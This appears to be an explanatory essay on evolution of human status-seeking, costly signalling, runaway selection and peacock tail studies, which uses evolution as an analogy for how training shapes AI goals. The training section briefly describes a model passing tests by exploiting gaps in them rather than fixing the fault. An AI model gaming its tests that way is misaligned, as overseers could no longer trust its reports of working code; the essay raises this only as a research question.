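# Genes, status and display in humans, and what evolution can tell us about the goals of AI systems

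## What it means to say that genes or training explain a goal

Humans compete for status, meaning the respect, deference or influence that other people grant them, and they spend money and effort to show that they have it. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists have tried to explain this behaviour by natural selection. AI safety researchers draw on the same explanation when they compare how evolution produced human wants with how companies train AI systems, and ask whether trained systems may end up with goals that nobody intended. Both groups rely on the idea that a process with no aims of its own, such as selection or training, can explain why something else has aims.

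Suppose a man spends four months' salary on a Swiss watch, although his phone already tells the time. One explanation is that he wants to spread his genes and thinks the watch will help. Another is that he wants admiration for its own sake, and has this desire because ancestors who had it left more descendants. A third is that he learned from advertisements and from the men at his office that a successful person wears a watch like this one.

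A man who seeks his colleagues' admiration could truthfully deny that he wants to spread his genes, because that is a claim about his mind. His denial has no bearing on whether selection among his ancestors explains his desire for admiration, which is a claim about history. An explanation based on what he learned in his own lifetime is compatible with the one about his ancestors. Selection may have left him with the desire for admiration, while his colleagues taught him what earns it.

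### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. Suppose some birds in a flock inherit slightly thicker beaks, crack more seeds and raise more chicks. The chicks tend to inherit the beak, so thick beaks become more common. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, insisted that selection requires differences in design to cause differences in reproduction. If a bird leaves the most chicks by luck, because a hawk ate its neighbours, its success isn't evidence about beaks. Fitness in this sense is the average number of offspring left by animals with a given design.

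An adaptation is a trait that selection produced because of what the trait did. Symons spelled out what calling a trait an adaptation implies, and for the desire for admiration it implies a lot. People in the past must have differed, partly for genetic reasons, in how much they wanted admiration. Those who wanted it more must have left more descendants because they wanted it, and not because of good health that happened to go with the desire. The genes involved must then have spread until the desire became a normal part of human psychology. The claim does not imply that one man craves admiration more than his brother does because of a genetic difference between them. Consistent selection tends to use up genetic variation, as Symons pointed out, so a trait that selection has favoured for long enough usually shows little heritable difference between individuals.

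A heritable variant can also reach the next generation through relatives. A man's sister carries many of the variants that he carries, and her children inherit some of them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton built this into a measure, inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reproduce Hamilton's weights: one-half for siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins. Hamilton's rule then gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense:

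rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

Some male wild turkeys display alone to females, while others display in coalitions of two to four, in which only the dominant male mates. Krakauer's *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys* (2005) used genetic measures of relatedness and reproduction to investigate why the other males help. The one earlier direct test on animals that display together had found that the partners were unrelated, but the turkeys in a coalition were about as closely related as brothers. Tough Little Birds' *Featured paper* (2012) works through the calculation. Dominant males had on average 6.1 more chicks than males who displayed alone, so b = 6.1. Males who displayed alone had 0.9 chicks on average, which is what a helper gives up, so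 c = 0.9. With r at one-half, rb is 3.05, well above c. Helping is favoured whenever r is above about 0.15, so on these figures a half-brother would still gain by helping, but a cousin would not.

If the extra chicks count towards the helper's inclusive fitness, they cannot also count towards the dominant male's, because counting the same offspring twice gives wrong predictions. Wild and West argue that recent criticisms of inclusive fitness, and a proposed replacement that its inventors call "folk inclusive fitness", are mistaken about how much of other animals' effect Hamilton meant to subtract.

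Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, brought together evidence for the rule from birds, mammals and social insects. But Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, conceded to critics that the most general, statistical version of the rule is close to a tautology, like saying that a candidate becomes US president if and only if they get at least 270 electoral votes. Prediction requires versions with stronger assumptions. Inclusive fitness also makes sense as a property of one animal only if the effects of different helpers on the same parent's offspring add up. Birch thought this unlikely to hold exactly in nature, though it holds approximately when selection is weak in a particular way. These limits matter little for the man with the watch. A disposition can spread through its effects on kin, so the number of his own children cannot settle where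 his desire for admiration came from.

### Two kinds of "why"

Durante and Griskevicius (2016), in *Evolution and consumer behavior*, give two explanations of why people love cake. One is that cake tastes good. This is a proximate explanation, which gives the motive or mechanism that produces the behaviour now. The other is that ancestors who were strongly drawn to sugar and fat were more likely to get enough calories where calories were scarce, so they survived and passed on the taste. This is an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason selection favoured the trait. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, hold that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both. Some philosophers, including Calcott (2013) in *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading*, distrust the distinction,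 but it is useful in the case of the watch. "He wants admiration" is a proximate explanation, and "His ancestors gained by wanting it" is an ultimate one. The ultimate explanation does not make his desire any less sincere.

Culture is harder to classify. Durante and Griskevicius list attaining status among seven challenges that human ancestors faced repeatedly, and they add that even learned behaviour has an evolutionary component, because the brain that does the learning evolved. That is true, but it is equally true of learning chess openings. Their scheme also allows for by-products, such as a fear of harmless snakes that comes with the fear of poisonous ones, and for noise, such as a rare fear of flowers, so almost any behaviour fits somewhere in it. Knowing that the brain evolved doesn't help answer the narrower and more useful question of whether selection produced a mechanism specifically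 for seeking rank, or general abilities to learn and imitate that people then apply to whatever their society rewards.

### Pursuing fitness and executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms execute adaptations, meaning that they carry out dispositions that served fitness in ancestral conditions, whether or not those dispositions still do. They traced much confusion to the mistake of concluding that organisms are trying to maximize their fitness because selection favours it.

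One example comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from the earliest ages and later showed no sexual interest in one another. Inbreeding reduces fitness because it brings harmful recessive genes together. Ancestral humans had no test for kinship, but the children they spent their first years with were usually siblings, so selection could favour a mechanism that dampened desire between people who had been close in early childhood. Children in the kibbutzim had that early closeness, so the mechanism dampened their desire even though they were unrelated. Someone pursuing fitness would have recognised that an unrelated person from the same nursery was a suitable match.

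Symons made the same point about sugar, arguing that the taste for it is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. He also described the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, among whom about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Smoking ruined their health. Smokers were also poorer, and wealthier Efe men were more likely to get wives. Symons saw no reason to expect that smoking had a hidden benefit, since the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them. A researcher who assumes that people pursue fitness would have to look for one.

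Not everyone in the field agreed. Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social behaviour comes from applying one deep rule, something like "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", to different circumstances. Austin Hughes thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. This objection has some force, because nobody can observe our ancestors and stories about them are easy to make up. Tooby and Cosmides replied that adaptations are themselves a record of the past, because an intricate fit between a mechanism and an ancient problem is very unlikely to arise by chance. That reply is decisive for the eye, but it is weaker for the desire for admiration, whose workings nobody has mapped in nearly as much detail.

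The distinction changes what counts as evidence. If people pursued fitness, those who seek status today should have more surviving kin as a result, even with contraception available. If people execute adaptations, status seekers may or may not have more surviving kin. Symons warned against drawing strong conclusions from such counts in either direction. Fever, his example, may well help to fight infection, yet the animals with the highest fevers could leave fewer offspring because they were the sickest to begin with. A separate problem is why selection would produce indirect motives when a plain wish for descendants looks much more efficient. Biologists and economists have tried to model this.

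### What genes are, and what they "want"

It is unclear what wanting to spread one's genes would mean, because "gene" has two senses. It can mean a unit of heredity, as Gregor Mendel inferred from crossing peas, or a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes RNA. The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* shows why the difference matters. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, animals could do very well by packing every cell with spare copies of the genome, since DNA takes up only a tiny part of the resources an animal puts into its body. Animals don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. Spare molecules in a blood cell or a liver cell are lost when the body dies, whereas a variant becomes more common when more individuals in the next generation carry it. There are exceptions, such as transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves and insert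 the copies elsewhere in the genome. Offspring can inherit the added copies if this happens in the cells that produce eggs or sperm.

If "genes" means inherited traits, a man who wants children who take after him already wants something close to what selection favours, even if he has never heard of DNA. The essay makes this point against people who think that humans care nothing about their genes, and the correction is fair. It explains less about why he might want a status symbol such as a watch, which doesn't inherit his traits.

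Biologists sometimes write that genes "want" or "try" to do things. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, revisit Richard Dawkins's argument in *The Selfish Gene* that this language is acceptable as long as it can be translated back into literal terms. Saying that genes are trying to increase their numbers is short for saying that genes with effects that increase their numbers tend to be the ones we find around us. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth still objected that genes "do not 'want' anything" and that evolution is a mechanical process of changing gene frequencies.

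Describing genes as if they had interests has still led to a successful prediction. In mammals, a few hundred genes are more active, or active only, when they come from one particular parent. David Haig considered a gene that makes a fetus draw more food from its mother, and asked how this would affect the prospects of each parent's copy. The mother's later children may well carry the copy that came from her, so taking more food harms that copy's prospects. Those children may have a different father, so it harms the father's copy less. Haig predicted that such a gene would be less active when it came from the mother, and the evidence has largely supported this. Population geneticists confirmed that this kind of difference can evolve, using models that don't refer to interests.

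That record also answers an objection in *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream*, that calling genes selfish is vacuous because success in multiplying is both the definition of selfishness and the only test of it. The objection is right about the word "selfish" on its own, but Haig's prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

Birch's review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes genes from animals. An animal with several possible behaviours faces something like a choice, and one can ask which option would serve it best. A gene does nothing like choosing. One variant replaces another in a population, and we picture this as a decision because the real process is hard to visualize. Having a purpose is also not enough to make something an agent. Birch gives the example of a watch, whose parts all work towards one end, though nobody regards the watch as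 pursuing it. So the sentence "his genes want him to buy it" is a claim about the reproduction of people long dead and does not reveal a second, secret motive in the buyer.

### How training shapes a language model

AI developers shape behaviour by other means. Chatbots are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

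Developers then run the network over enormous amounts of text and measure its error at each step, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. Suppose a sentence begins "he wore the watch on his" and continues with "wrist". A network that gave "wrist" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.61; at a probability of 0.5 the error would be about 0.69. Calculus yields, for every weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent is the training method that changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

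new weight = old weight − (step size × rate of change of the error)

After many such steps, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason and what they care about.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The model produces whole answers, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a piece of software and three attempts pass the tests. In a common form of the method, the update raises the probability of the steps in those three attempts and lowers it for the steps in the other five. Gradients still guide the changes to the weights, but they now depend on the score instead of the next word in the text. Because the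 score here depends only on whether the tests pass, an attempt that passes because the model found the fault gets the same score as one that passes because the model exploited a gap in the tests.

The same question arises for a model that keeps working until the tests pass. It may be aiming at the score. It may be aiming at working software, because attempts with that aim tended to score well. Or it may be following a habit it learned from programmers' writing before any of its work was graded. Training explains the behaviour in all three cases, just as selection would be part of the explanation for the man buying the watch, whatever his motive. Knowing that training produced the behaviour therefore doesn't tell us which of the three is true.

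The first question is whether natural selection on genes explains why people spend so much on rank and on being seen to have it, and if so, whether it explains the desire for status, the choice to display it with something like an expensive watch, or both. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet it left humans wanting admiration, sweet food and love. The second question is whether we should therefore expect AI systems to end up wanting something other than what their developers trained them for.

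## How a costly display can be honest, and what the peacock's tail shows

The man with the Swiss watch earns admiration only if other people take the watch as evidence of something about him. Biologists call a trait or act a signal if it evolved, or if someone uses it, to influence others by informing them. A display is a conspicuous signal, such as a stag's roar or a peacock's tail. However, exaggerating a display should benefit whoever does it. If females prefer males who look strong, weak males would also gain by looking strong. Once most of them did so, females could no longer judge a male's strength by his looks and would do better to ignore them. Males would then gain nothing by looking strong, yet peacocks still grow conspicuous tails and peahens still look at them.

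Sometimes an animal has no reason to send a false signal. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) gives the example of a lost joey calling for its mother. Both want her to find it, so a misleading call would do the joey no good. In other cases an animal can't produce the false signal, as when a toad's body size sets the pitch of its croak. But a peacock gains from mating with a peahen whether or not he is the best male she could have found, and nothing obvious stops a feeble male from growing long feathers.

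### Zahavi's test and Spence's graduates

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are costly to send. In *The Handicap Principle*, a hostile history of the idea, Penn and Számadó (2019) quote his description of a handicap as "a kind of test imposed on the individual". Suppose that all the young males in a population grow long tails, and that half of these males are strong. If 60 per cent of the strong males survive to breed despite the tail, but only 10 per cent of the weak ones do, then six out of every seven survivors are strong. A female who picks a survivor will therefore probably get a strong male.

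The biologist John Maynard Smith objected that the peahen's sons inherit the tail as well as the strength, and that the tail tests strength only because it kills some of the males that carry it. It isn't obvious that she benefits overall from her choice, and the first three mathematical models of the idea found that she doesn't. Richard Dawkins added that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and only one eye.

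Zahavi offered a different mechanism in 1977. Males adjust the size of the display to their own condition, because a display of a given size harms a weak male more than a strong one. Weak males no longer have to die to make the display informative, since they do better with a small tail. In 1990 Alan Grafen turned this into a model in which males differ in a quality that females cannot see and must infer from the display. He found an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no male or female could do better by behaving differently. In this equilibrium, better males displayed more, females judged them correctly, and the same display harmed a worse male more. Grafen said that he had vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed.

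Economists already had a model much like it. In 1973 Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell how able their applicants are. Suppose that education doesn't make anyone more able, but that less able people must spend more time, effort and money on it. Employers can then offer graduates a salary high enough that only the able will think a degree worth the trouble, and so identify the able by their degrees. Spence recognised that this works only if the able need less time, effort or money to get a degree. He set aside attributes such as height, which he thought uninteresting because applicants can't fake them.

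### What the honest male pays and what the faker would pay

Suppose a display brings any male who makes it 10 units of benefit, because females believe it, and costs a strong male 4 units and a weak male 12. A strong male gains 6 by displaying and a weak male would lose 2, so only strong males display, and females are right to believe them. If the display cost the strong male nothing, he would gain 10 and the weak male would still lose 2, so the display would be just as honest. It would remain honest even if the strong male also benefited from it in some way unrelated to its effect on females.

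| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Who gains by displaying | Is the display informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | only the strong | yes |
| 0 | 12 | only the strong | yes |
| −1 (a benefit) | 12 | only the strong | yes |
| 4 | 4 | both | no |
| 8 | 9 | both | no |

The last row has the most expensive display for a strong male, and it is worthless as information. When the benefit is the same for everyone, the display separates the two types only if

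cost to the strong < benefit < cost to the weak

So the display stays honest because it costs one type of male more than the other, provided that the benefit falls between the two costs. The honest male's own cost doesn't help keep the display honest, and it must not be so high that he gives up too. Costs can even be equal if benefits differ. H. C. J. Godfray modelled chicks begging for food, where a hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one. If begging costs every chick 5, and the meal is worth 10 to the hungry one and 3 to the full one, only the hungry chick begs.

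This leaves the question of why a strong male would ever bear a large cost. One answer is that he has to grow a tail too big for a weak male to benefit from matching, so his cost is higher when each unit of tail costs weak males less. Suppose each unit costs a strong male 0.4 and a weak male 1.2, and the benefit is still 10. A weak male could gain by growing up to 8.3 units, so a strong male has to grow slightly more than that to stand out, which costs him about 3.3. If each unit cost the weak male 5 instead, a strong male could stand out with just over 2 units, at a cost of about 0.8.

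Most real displays vary continuously, and so does quality. For such cases Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived the general condition. Take a begging chick again. Let V(x) be the value to the chick of getting an amount x of food, and T(x) the effect on its fitness of begging for that amount, which is negative if begging is costly. The chick's fitness is

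w(x) = V(x) + T(x)

Write x* for the amount that the parent would give if it could see how much the chick needed. Begging is honest and stable when the chick also does best by asking for x*, so w must have a peak there. This requires

T′(x*) = −V′(x*) and T″(x*) < −V″(x*)

The equation means that, at x*, asking for slightly more food harms the chick exactly as much as the extra food helps it. The inequality ensures that x* is a maximum and not a minimum. Neither condition contains T(x*), the harm that an honest chick actually incurs by asking.

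For example, let V(x) = 10x − x², so that a chick free to choose would take 5 units, and let the parent's best amount be 3. At 3 units, extra food is worth 4 per unit to the chick, so begging must lower its fitness by 4 for each extra unit it asks for. Any function of the form T(x) = K − 4(x − 3) will do this. The chick's fitness is then 6x − x² + 12 + K, which peaks at x = 3 whatever K is, so the chick asks for 3 units. This honest request lowers its fitness by 2 if K is −2, has no effect if K is 0, and raises it by 2 if K is 2.

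A peacock's fitness is his survival multiplied by his mating success, because a dead male doesn't mate. The condition for honesty therefore compares proportional changes. At the honest level of display, a slight exaggeration that would raise mating success by 1 per cent must lower survival by 1 per cent. The terms separate less cleanly here, but Számadó and colleagues still found honest equilibria with free or beneficial signals.

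Magnus Enquist had already described a case in 1985 where signals are honest without being costly to make. Two animals compete for food, and each first signals either "strong" or "weak". A weak animal that signals strength will win food from other weak animals without a fight, but it will sometimes have to fight a strong one. If it loses more in those fights than it gains by bluffing, weak animals do better to signal weakness. Only the bluffer bears these losses, which is close to how rank often works.

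### The quarrel over the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó conclude from results like these that biologists should reject the handicap principle. They accept Zahavi's idea of 1977 and Grafen's mathematics, but deny that either supports the claim that signals are honest because they are costly. They argue that in Grafen's model, selection favours a display despite its cost, as Darwin thought, and each male invests the amount that suits his condition. Zahavi insisted that signals must be wasteful, and eventually proposed a separate process, "signal selection", that favours waste where ordinary selection favours efficiency, but he never explained how it would work. Penn and Számadó point out that if the extra cost serves a function, it is an investment and not a waste.

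Számadó and colleagues trace the cost that Grafen's honest males bear to two assumptions, that a bigger display always costs more and that the lowest-quality males make no display and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions mean that every other male must bear some cost, but without them an honest male need not. Grafen had written that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap", but his general setting doesn't support so broad a claim.

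Critics of the handicap principle propose replacing it with signalling trade-off theory, which Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) set out in *A general signalling theory*. An animal that puts energy into feathers has less for fighting disease, and how much resistance it gives up for a given display depends on its condition. If this trade-off differs enough between strong and weak animals, each does best with a different display, so the display reveals its condition. If the trade-off is the same for both, nothing prevents bluffing. The theory therefore covers deception, which the handicap principle handled badly. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, a summary of the work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of animals that display more when they are close to death. They have little future left, so they have less to lose by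 exaggerating than a healthy animal does.

The critics' empirical case is mixed. They are right that a signal can be both honest and costly without the cost making it honest, and they report no evidence that costlier signals are more reliable. Measurements have also shown that begging calls are less costly than many biologists assumed. But Számadó and colleagues also cite a 1982 experiment, in which Malte Andersson altered the tails of male widowbirds, as evidence against Zahavi because it shows that a long tail brings a net benefit. Zahavi never denied that it does, since in his account the peacock's tail also brings it more mates.

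Defenders of costly signalling have mostly conceded that honest senders need not bear a cost, but they have kept the theory's name. Fraser had argued before this dispute that the central insight was always that deception is possible but doesn't benefit the deceiver. On that definition, honest signals can have no cost, and a signal counts as costly if others punish those who fake it. He allowed that such punishment may occur mainly, or only, among humans. The punishment also needs explaining, because it takes time and carries risks, so somebody has to gain by doing it. Michael Beecher, a more traditional defender, held that the handicap principle will keep some honesty in any signalling system, even as theorists continue to modify it. Penn and Számadó (2021) replied that the principle should be rejected rather than modified.

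The most interesting defence came from Grafen himself. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) suppose that a trait such as tail length was useful for something else before females paid attention to it, and that its most useful size was larger in better males. A weak male who grows a strong male's tail is then further from his own best size than the strong male is, so the tail harms him more. The more steeply the best size rises with quality, the greater this extra harm, and the less a strong male has to exaggerate to stand out. With the model's other quantities set to 1, the exaggeration among the best males approaches 0.5 when the slope is 2, and 2 when the slope is 0.5. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the barn swallow's tail began as a strong indication of quality, which would explain why it isn't much longer than flight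 requires, and that the peacock's began as a weak one.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words, but there is a substantive question about whether honest displays should usually be expected to carry a cost. The model by Biernaskie and colleagues starts with the worst male having the tail length that would be best for him if females ignored it, so his display costs him nothing. This resembles the assumption that the critics blame for Grafen's result, but it is reasonable, since a male whom females already recognise as the worst has nothing to gain from a slightly longer tail. Competition to stand out is then likely to produce costly displays as a by-product, though the cost isn't what makes them believable.

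### Runaway selection

All of this assumes that females look at the tail because it carries information about the male. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of mathematical genetics, saw that the tail might not need to be informative. Suppose that some females prefer longer tails, for whatever reason, and that both the preference and tail length are heritable. Females with the preference mate with long-tailed males. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for both traits, though only the sons show the tail and only the daughters show the preference. Genes for long tails and genes for preferring them therefore occur in the same animals more often than they would by chance, even when they lie on different chromosomes.

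Long-tailed males now have more offspring because more females want them, and their offspring are also likely to carry the preference. The preference therefore spreads even though it doesn't help females survive. As it spreads, the advantage of a long tail grows, which spreads the preference further. In this process, called runaway selection, an ornament and the preference for it grow together, even if the ornament indicates nothing useful. A female gains from her preference only by having sons that other females find attractive.

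Fisher never wrote down the mathematics. Russell Lande did so in 1981, and Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, give his equations. In each generation,

change in average tail length = ½Gβ

change in average preference = ½Bβ

Here β is the total force of selection on the tail, from mating and survival together. G is the genetic variance of tail length, a measure of how much males differ in it for genetic reasons. B is the genetic covariance between tail and preference, a measure of how strongly the genes for the two are associated. The factor of ½ appears because selection acts only on males. The model includes no direct selection on the preference, which evolves through its genetic association with the tail and changes by B/G for each unit of change in tail length.

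For every average preference there is some tail length at which the extra matings exactly offset the extra deaths. These balance points form a line, and Lande's question was whether a population moves towards it or away from it. It runs away if

B/G > α + ε

where α and ε describe the strength of selection on survival and the kind and strength of the female preference. Their sum is the slope of the line, or how much the preference must grow to support one more centimetre of tail. Say that it must grow by 1.5 cm, and that the average preference is at present 3 cm more than the existing tail needs, so that tails are lengthening. If B/G is 0.5, a further centimetre of tail brings 0.5 cm of preference. The surplus falls from 3 cm to 2, and the population slows down as it nears the balance. If B/G is 2, the same centimetre brings 2 cm of preference, the surplus rises to 3.5, and the next centimetre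 comes faster.

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model used two genes, one for the ornament and one for the preference. It also has a line of balance points, with more common preferences supporting more common ornaments, but it can't produce ever-growing tails, because a gene can't spread any further once every animal has it. The model does show that the process needs a start, because the preference must already be fairly common before the ornament can spread, although this depends on exactly how females choose (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012, *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*). Fisher thought that females first used showy traits as a rough guide to health, so his runaway could begin with an honest signal and continue after the signal had stopped being useful.

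A stronger objection is that choosing takes time and exposes a female to predators. *Evolution of Female Preferences*, from CSHL Press, explains that if even slight selection acts directly on the preference in Lande's model, the population moves along the line until it reaches the preference that is best for females. In some models this means no preference and no ornament. For a while many biologists thought this ruled out runaway selection. Mead and Arnold reviewed two decades of later models and found that runaway remained possible in every kind of scenario, including those in which the ornament indicates good genes. In some models, ornaments grow and shrink in endless cycles. Mead and Arnold still thought that natural populations probably settle at a balance more often than they run away, since a runaway needs more extreme values of B and G. But there is evidence for the genetic link that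 runaway requires, and Day, another theorist, described the link as present in many species.

Runaway selection and honest signalling are therefore not mutually exclusive, and a peahen's preference for long tails would fit both. If the tail indicates a male's condition or his genes, however, chicks with showy fathers should tend to grow and survive better, whereas under pure runaway selection a peahen who chooses a showy male gains only attractive sons.

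### What peahens choose

Marion Petrie began the modern work on peafowl in England. A peacock's tail carries rings of colour called eyespots, and Petrie found that a female visiting several males routinely picked the one displaying the most eyespots. Females might have been responding to something else about those males, such as their age or vigour, so Petrie also altered males' tails. The journalist Susan Milius reported in *Science News* that cutting 20 eyespots from a male's tail ruined his success in courtship, and that reattaching them restored it. This recovery makes it unlikely that the males failed merely because someone had caught and handled them.

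In 1994 Petrie reported that peacocks with more elaborate tails had chicks that grew and survived better. She had assigned peahens to peacocks at random, so the healthiest females couldn't choose the showiest males. This is the best evidence from peafowl that the tail indicates something useful, and purely runaway selection wouldn't predict it. But random pairing doesn't rule out that hens put more into their eggs after mating with males they find attractive, which could also explain the result.

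The challenge came from Takahashi, Arita and colleagues (2008), who watched a feral population in Japan for seven years, following both males and females. They published the result as *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains*. (The "train" is the long feathers that most people call the tail.) The peahens showed no preference for longer trains, more eyespots or a more symmetrical arrangement of eyespots. The researchers suggested that the preference had faded over evolutionary time. According to a summary from the University of Maryland, *Peahens do not Prefer Peacocks with more Elaborate Trains*, they thought the tail might persist because receptive females still use it as some kind of cue. Roslyn Dakin, who later worked on the same question, recalled in Carleton University's *furious about eyespots* that the title was a jab at Petrie's earlier paper.

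Petrie, Adeline Loyau and other colleagues replied the same year. According to Rob Simmons's summary, they argued that the Japanese study may have included too few males and had measured the number of eyespots when density was what mattered. The second point came from a French study in which Loyau had found that females favoured more eyespots but shorter tails. More eyespots on a shorter tail make a denser pattern, and density did account for the females' choices. The explanation is plausible, but it shows how flexible the hypothesis had become, since "elaborate" now covered number, length and density, with length counting against a male. The French birds with the longest tails were the most dominant, according to Innovations Report's *Behavioural ecologists elucidated how peahens choose their mates, and why*. If that holds elsewhere, the tail may also signal to rivals, which studies of female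 choice alone would miss.

Dakin and Montgomerie (2011), in *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely*, did most to reconcile the findings. They studied three populations, two in Canada and one in the United States, and like the Japanese team they found that ordinary differences in eyespot number didn't predict mating success. They also repeated the removal experiment and confirmed that males who lost 20 or more of their outermost eyespots mated less. Both results can be true because adult males hardly differ in eyespot number. Nearly all of them grow about 165 to 170, and most of the variation comes from broken or missing feathers. Removing 20 takes away about 12 per cent, which leaves a male well outside the normal range. Callaway (2011), in *Size doesn't always matter for peacocks*, wrote that females don't necessarily choose the biggest tails but do reject small ones.

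That pattern is consistent with females having selected on the tail for so long that they have used up most of its heritable variation. Female preference could therefore have produced the tail even if males now differ little in it. So the null results don't refute either Fisher's idea or Zahavi's 1977 one, but they do count against using eyespot number as a fine measure of quality among healthy males today. It is also unclear whether females attend to the eyespots themselves. *A long tail of truth and beauty*, a study of how the feathers form, found that longer tails tend to have more eyespots, and nobody has yet shown which of the two directly affects mating.

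### Does the tail hold the peacock back?

Zahavi thought it obvious that the tail reduces a male's chances of survival. But Számadó and colleagues cite measurements by G. N. Askew (2014) and by N. K. Thavarajah and colleagues (2016) as showing that the tail doesn't hinder movement. They add that males with longer tails take off faster, but the paper they cite for this was about running, so that claim is best left aside.

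Besides possibly hindering movement, the tail has to be grown and may make a male easier for predators to see. The evidence on predators is mixed. The Japanese study found a link between longer tails and predation, but predators killed few birds, and the longest tails may have belonged to the oldest males. In England, Petrie reported in 1992 that predators were more likely to take males with low mating success. If attractive males do survive better, that would fit the idea that only males in good condition can sustain a large tail. It would be harder to reconcile with the idea that the tail is a test that males fail by dying.

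A tail that did a male no harm would be a puzzle for Fisher's account too, because in Lande's model only losses in survival counterbalance the females' preference for long tails. Whether the tail is an honest signal depends instead on what a sick or underfed male would lose by growing the tail of a healthy one. Comparing how well a healthy peacock moves with and without his tail feathers doesn't measure that loss.

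## Whether high status leads to more children

Selection could have produced the human desire for status only if people who gained status in the past had, on average, more surviving children or other relatives. Nobody can count the children of people who lived 50,000 years ago, so anthropologists have counted children in small societies with little modern medicine or contraception, and demographers have counted them in censuses and tax records.

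### Dominance and prestige

People defer to a gang leader because he can hurt them, and to a respected surgeon because they value her skill. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White used "dominance" for rank gained by force or threat, and "prestige" for rank that others grant freely for skill or influence. As *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* explains, they thought that people defer to the skilled in order to stay near them and learn. Humans rely on learning from others far more than any other species, so Henrich and Gil-White expected to find prestige only in humans. The study found both kinds of hierarchy in existing groups, but neither was related to knowledge of the group's task, which doesn't fit the learning explanation very well.

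According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, every study that measured both dominance and prestige, and controlled for their overlap, found that they were distinct. In practice they are hard to separate, because people may fear a big man as a fighter and also want him as a leader. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, review evidence that dominance affects reproduction independently of prestige. The man with the Swiss watch is presumably seeking prestige, since a watch is not threatening, although his wealth might also let him threaten to withhold money or work.

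### Men in nonindustrial societies

There is good reason to doubt that status much affected reproduction for most of human history. People lived by foraging until about 10,000 years ago, and many of the foragers anthropologists have described are egalitarian. In mobile bands the adults, or at least the men, decide by consensus. Leaders get little or no material benefit, and the others unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. If status began to affect reproduction only when some people owned herds and fields, selection has had little time to favour the desire for it.

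*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested this by combining 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill, material wealth or political influence. Only political influence is close to status itself, while the others tend to earn it. The outcomes included the number of wives, the number of children born and the number who survived.

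The overall correlation between status and reproduction was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to rise together and 1 means rising exactly in step. Differences in status therefore account for about 4 per cent of the differences in reproduction, and plenty of high-status men had few children. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend garden plots, 0.18 for farmers with ploughs or draught animals and 0.29 for herders. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the herders' figure rests on only 15 results. The foragers' figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.32. Because that whole range is above zero, the data are evidence that status made some difference among foragers, but they don't show that it mattered equally everywhere.

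The measure of status that the original researchers used also made little difference. Results varied much more between societies with similar economies. For instance, Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other Yanomamö men, but Waorani warriors had no such advantage, although both peoples live by gardening under similar political conditions.

The correlations depended more on how researchers measured reproduction, and on whether a society allowed polygyny, meaning marriage of one man to several wives:

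| Measure of reproduction | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (such as number of wives or age at marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Wife's quality (such as her age or productivity) | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |

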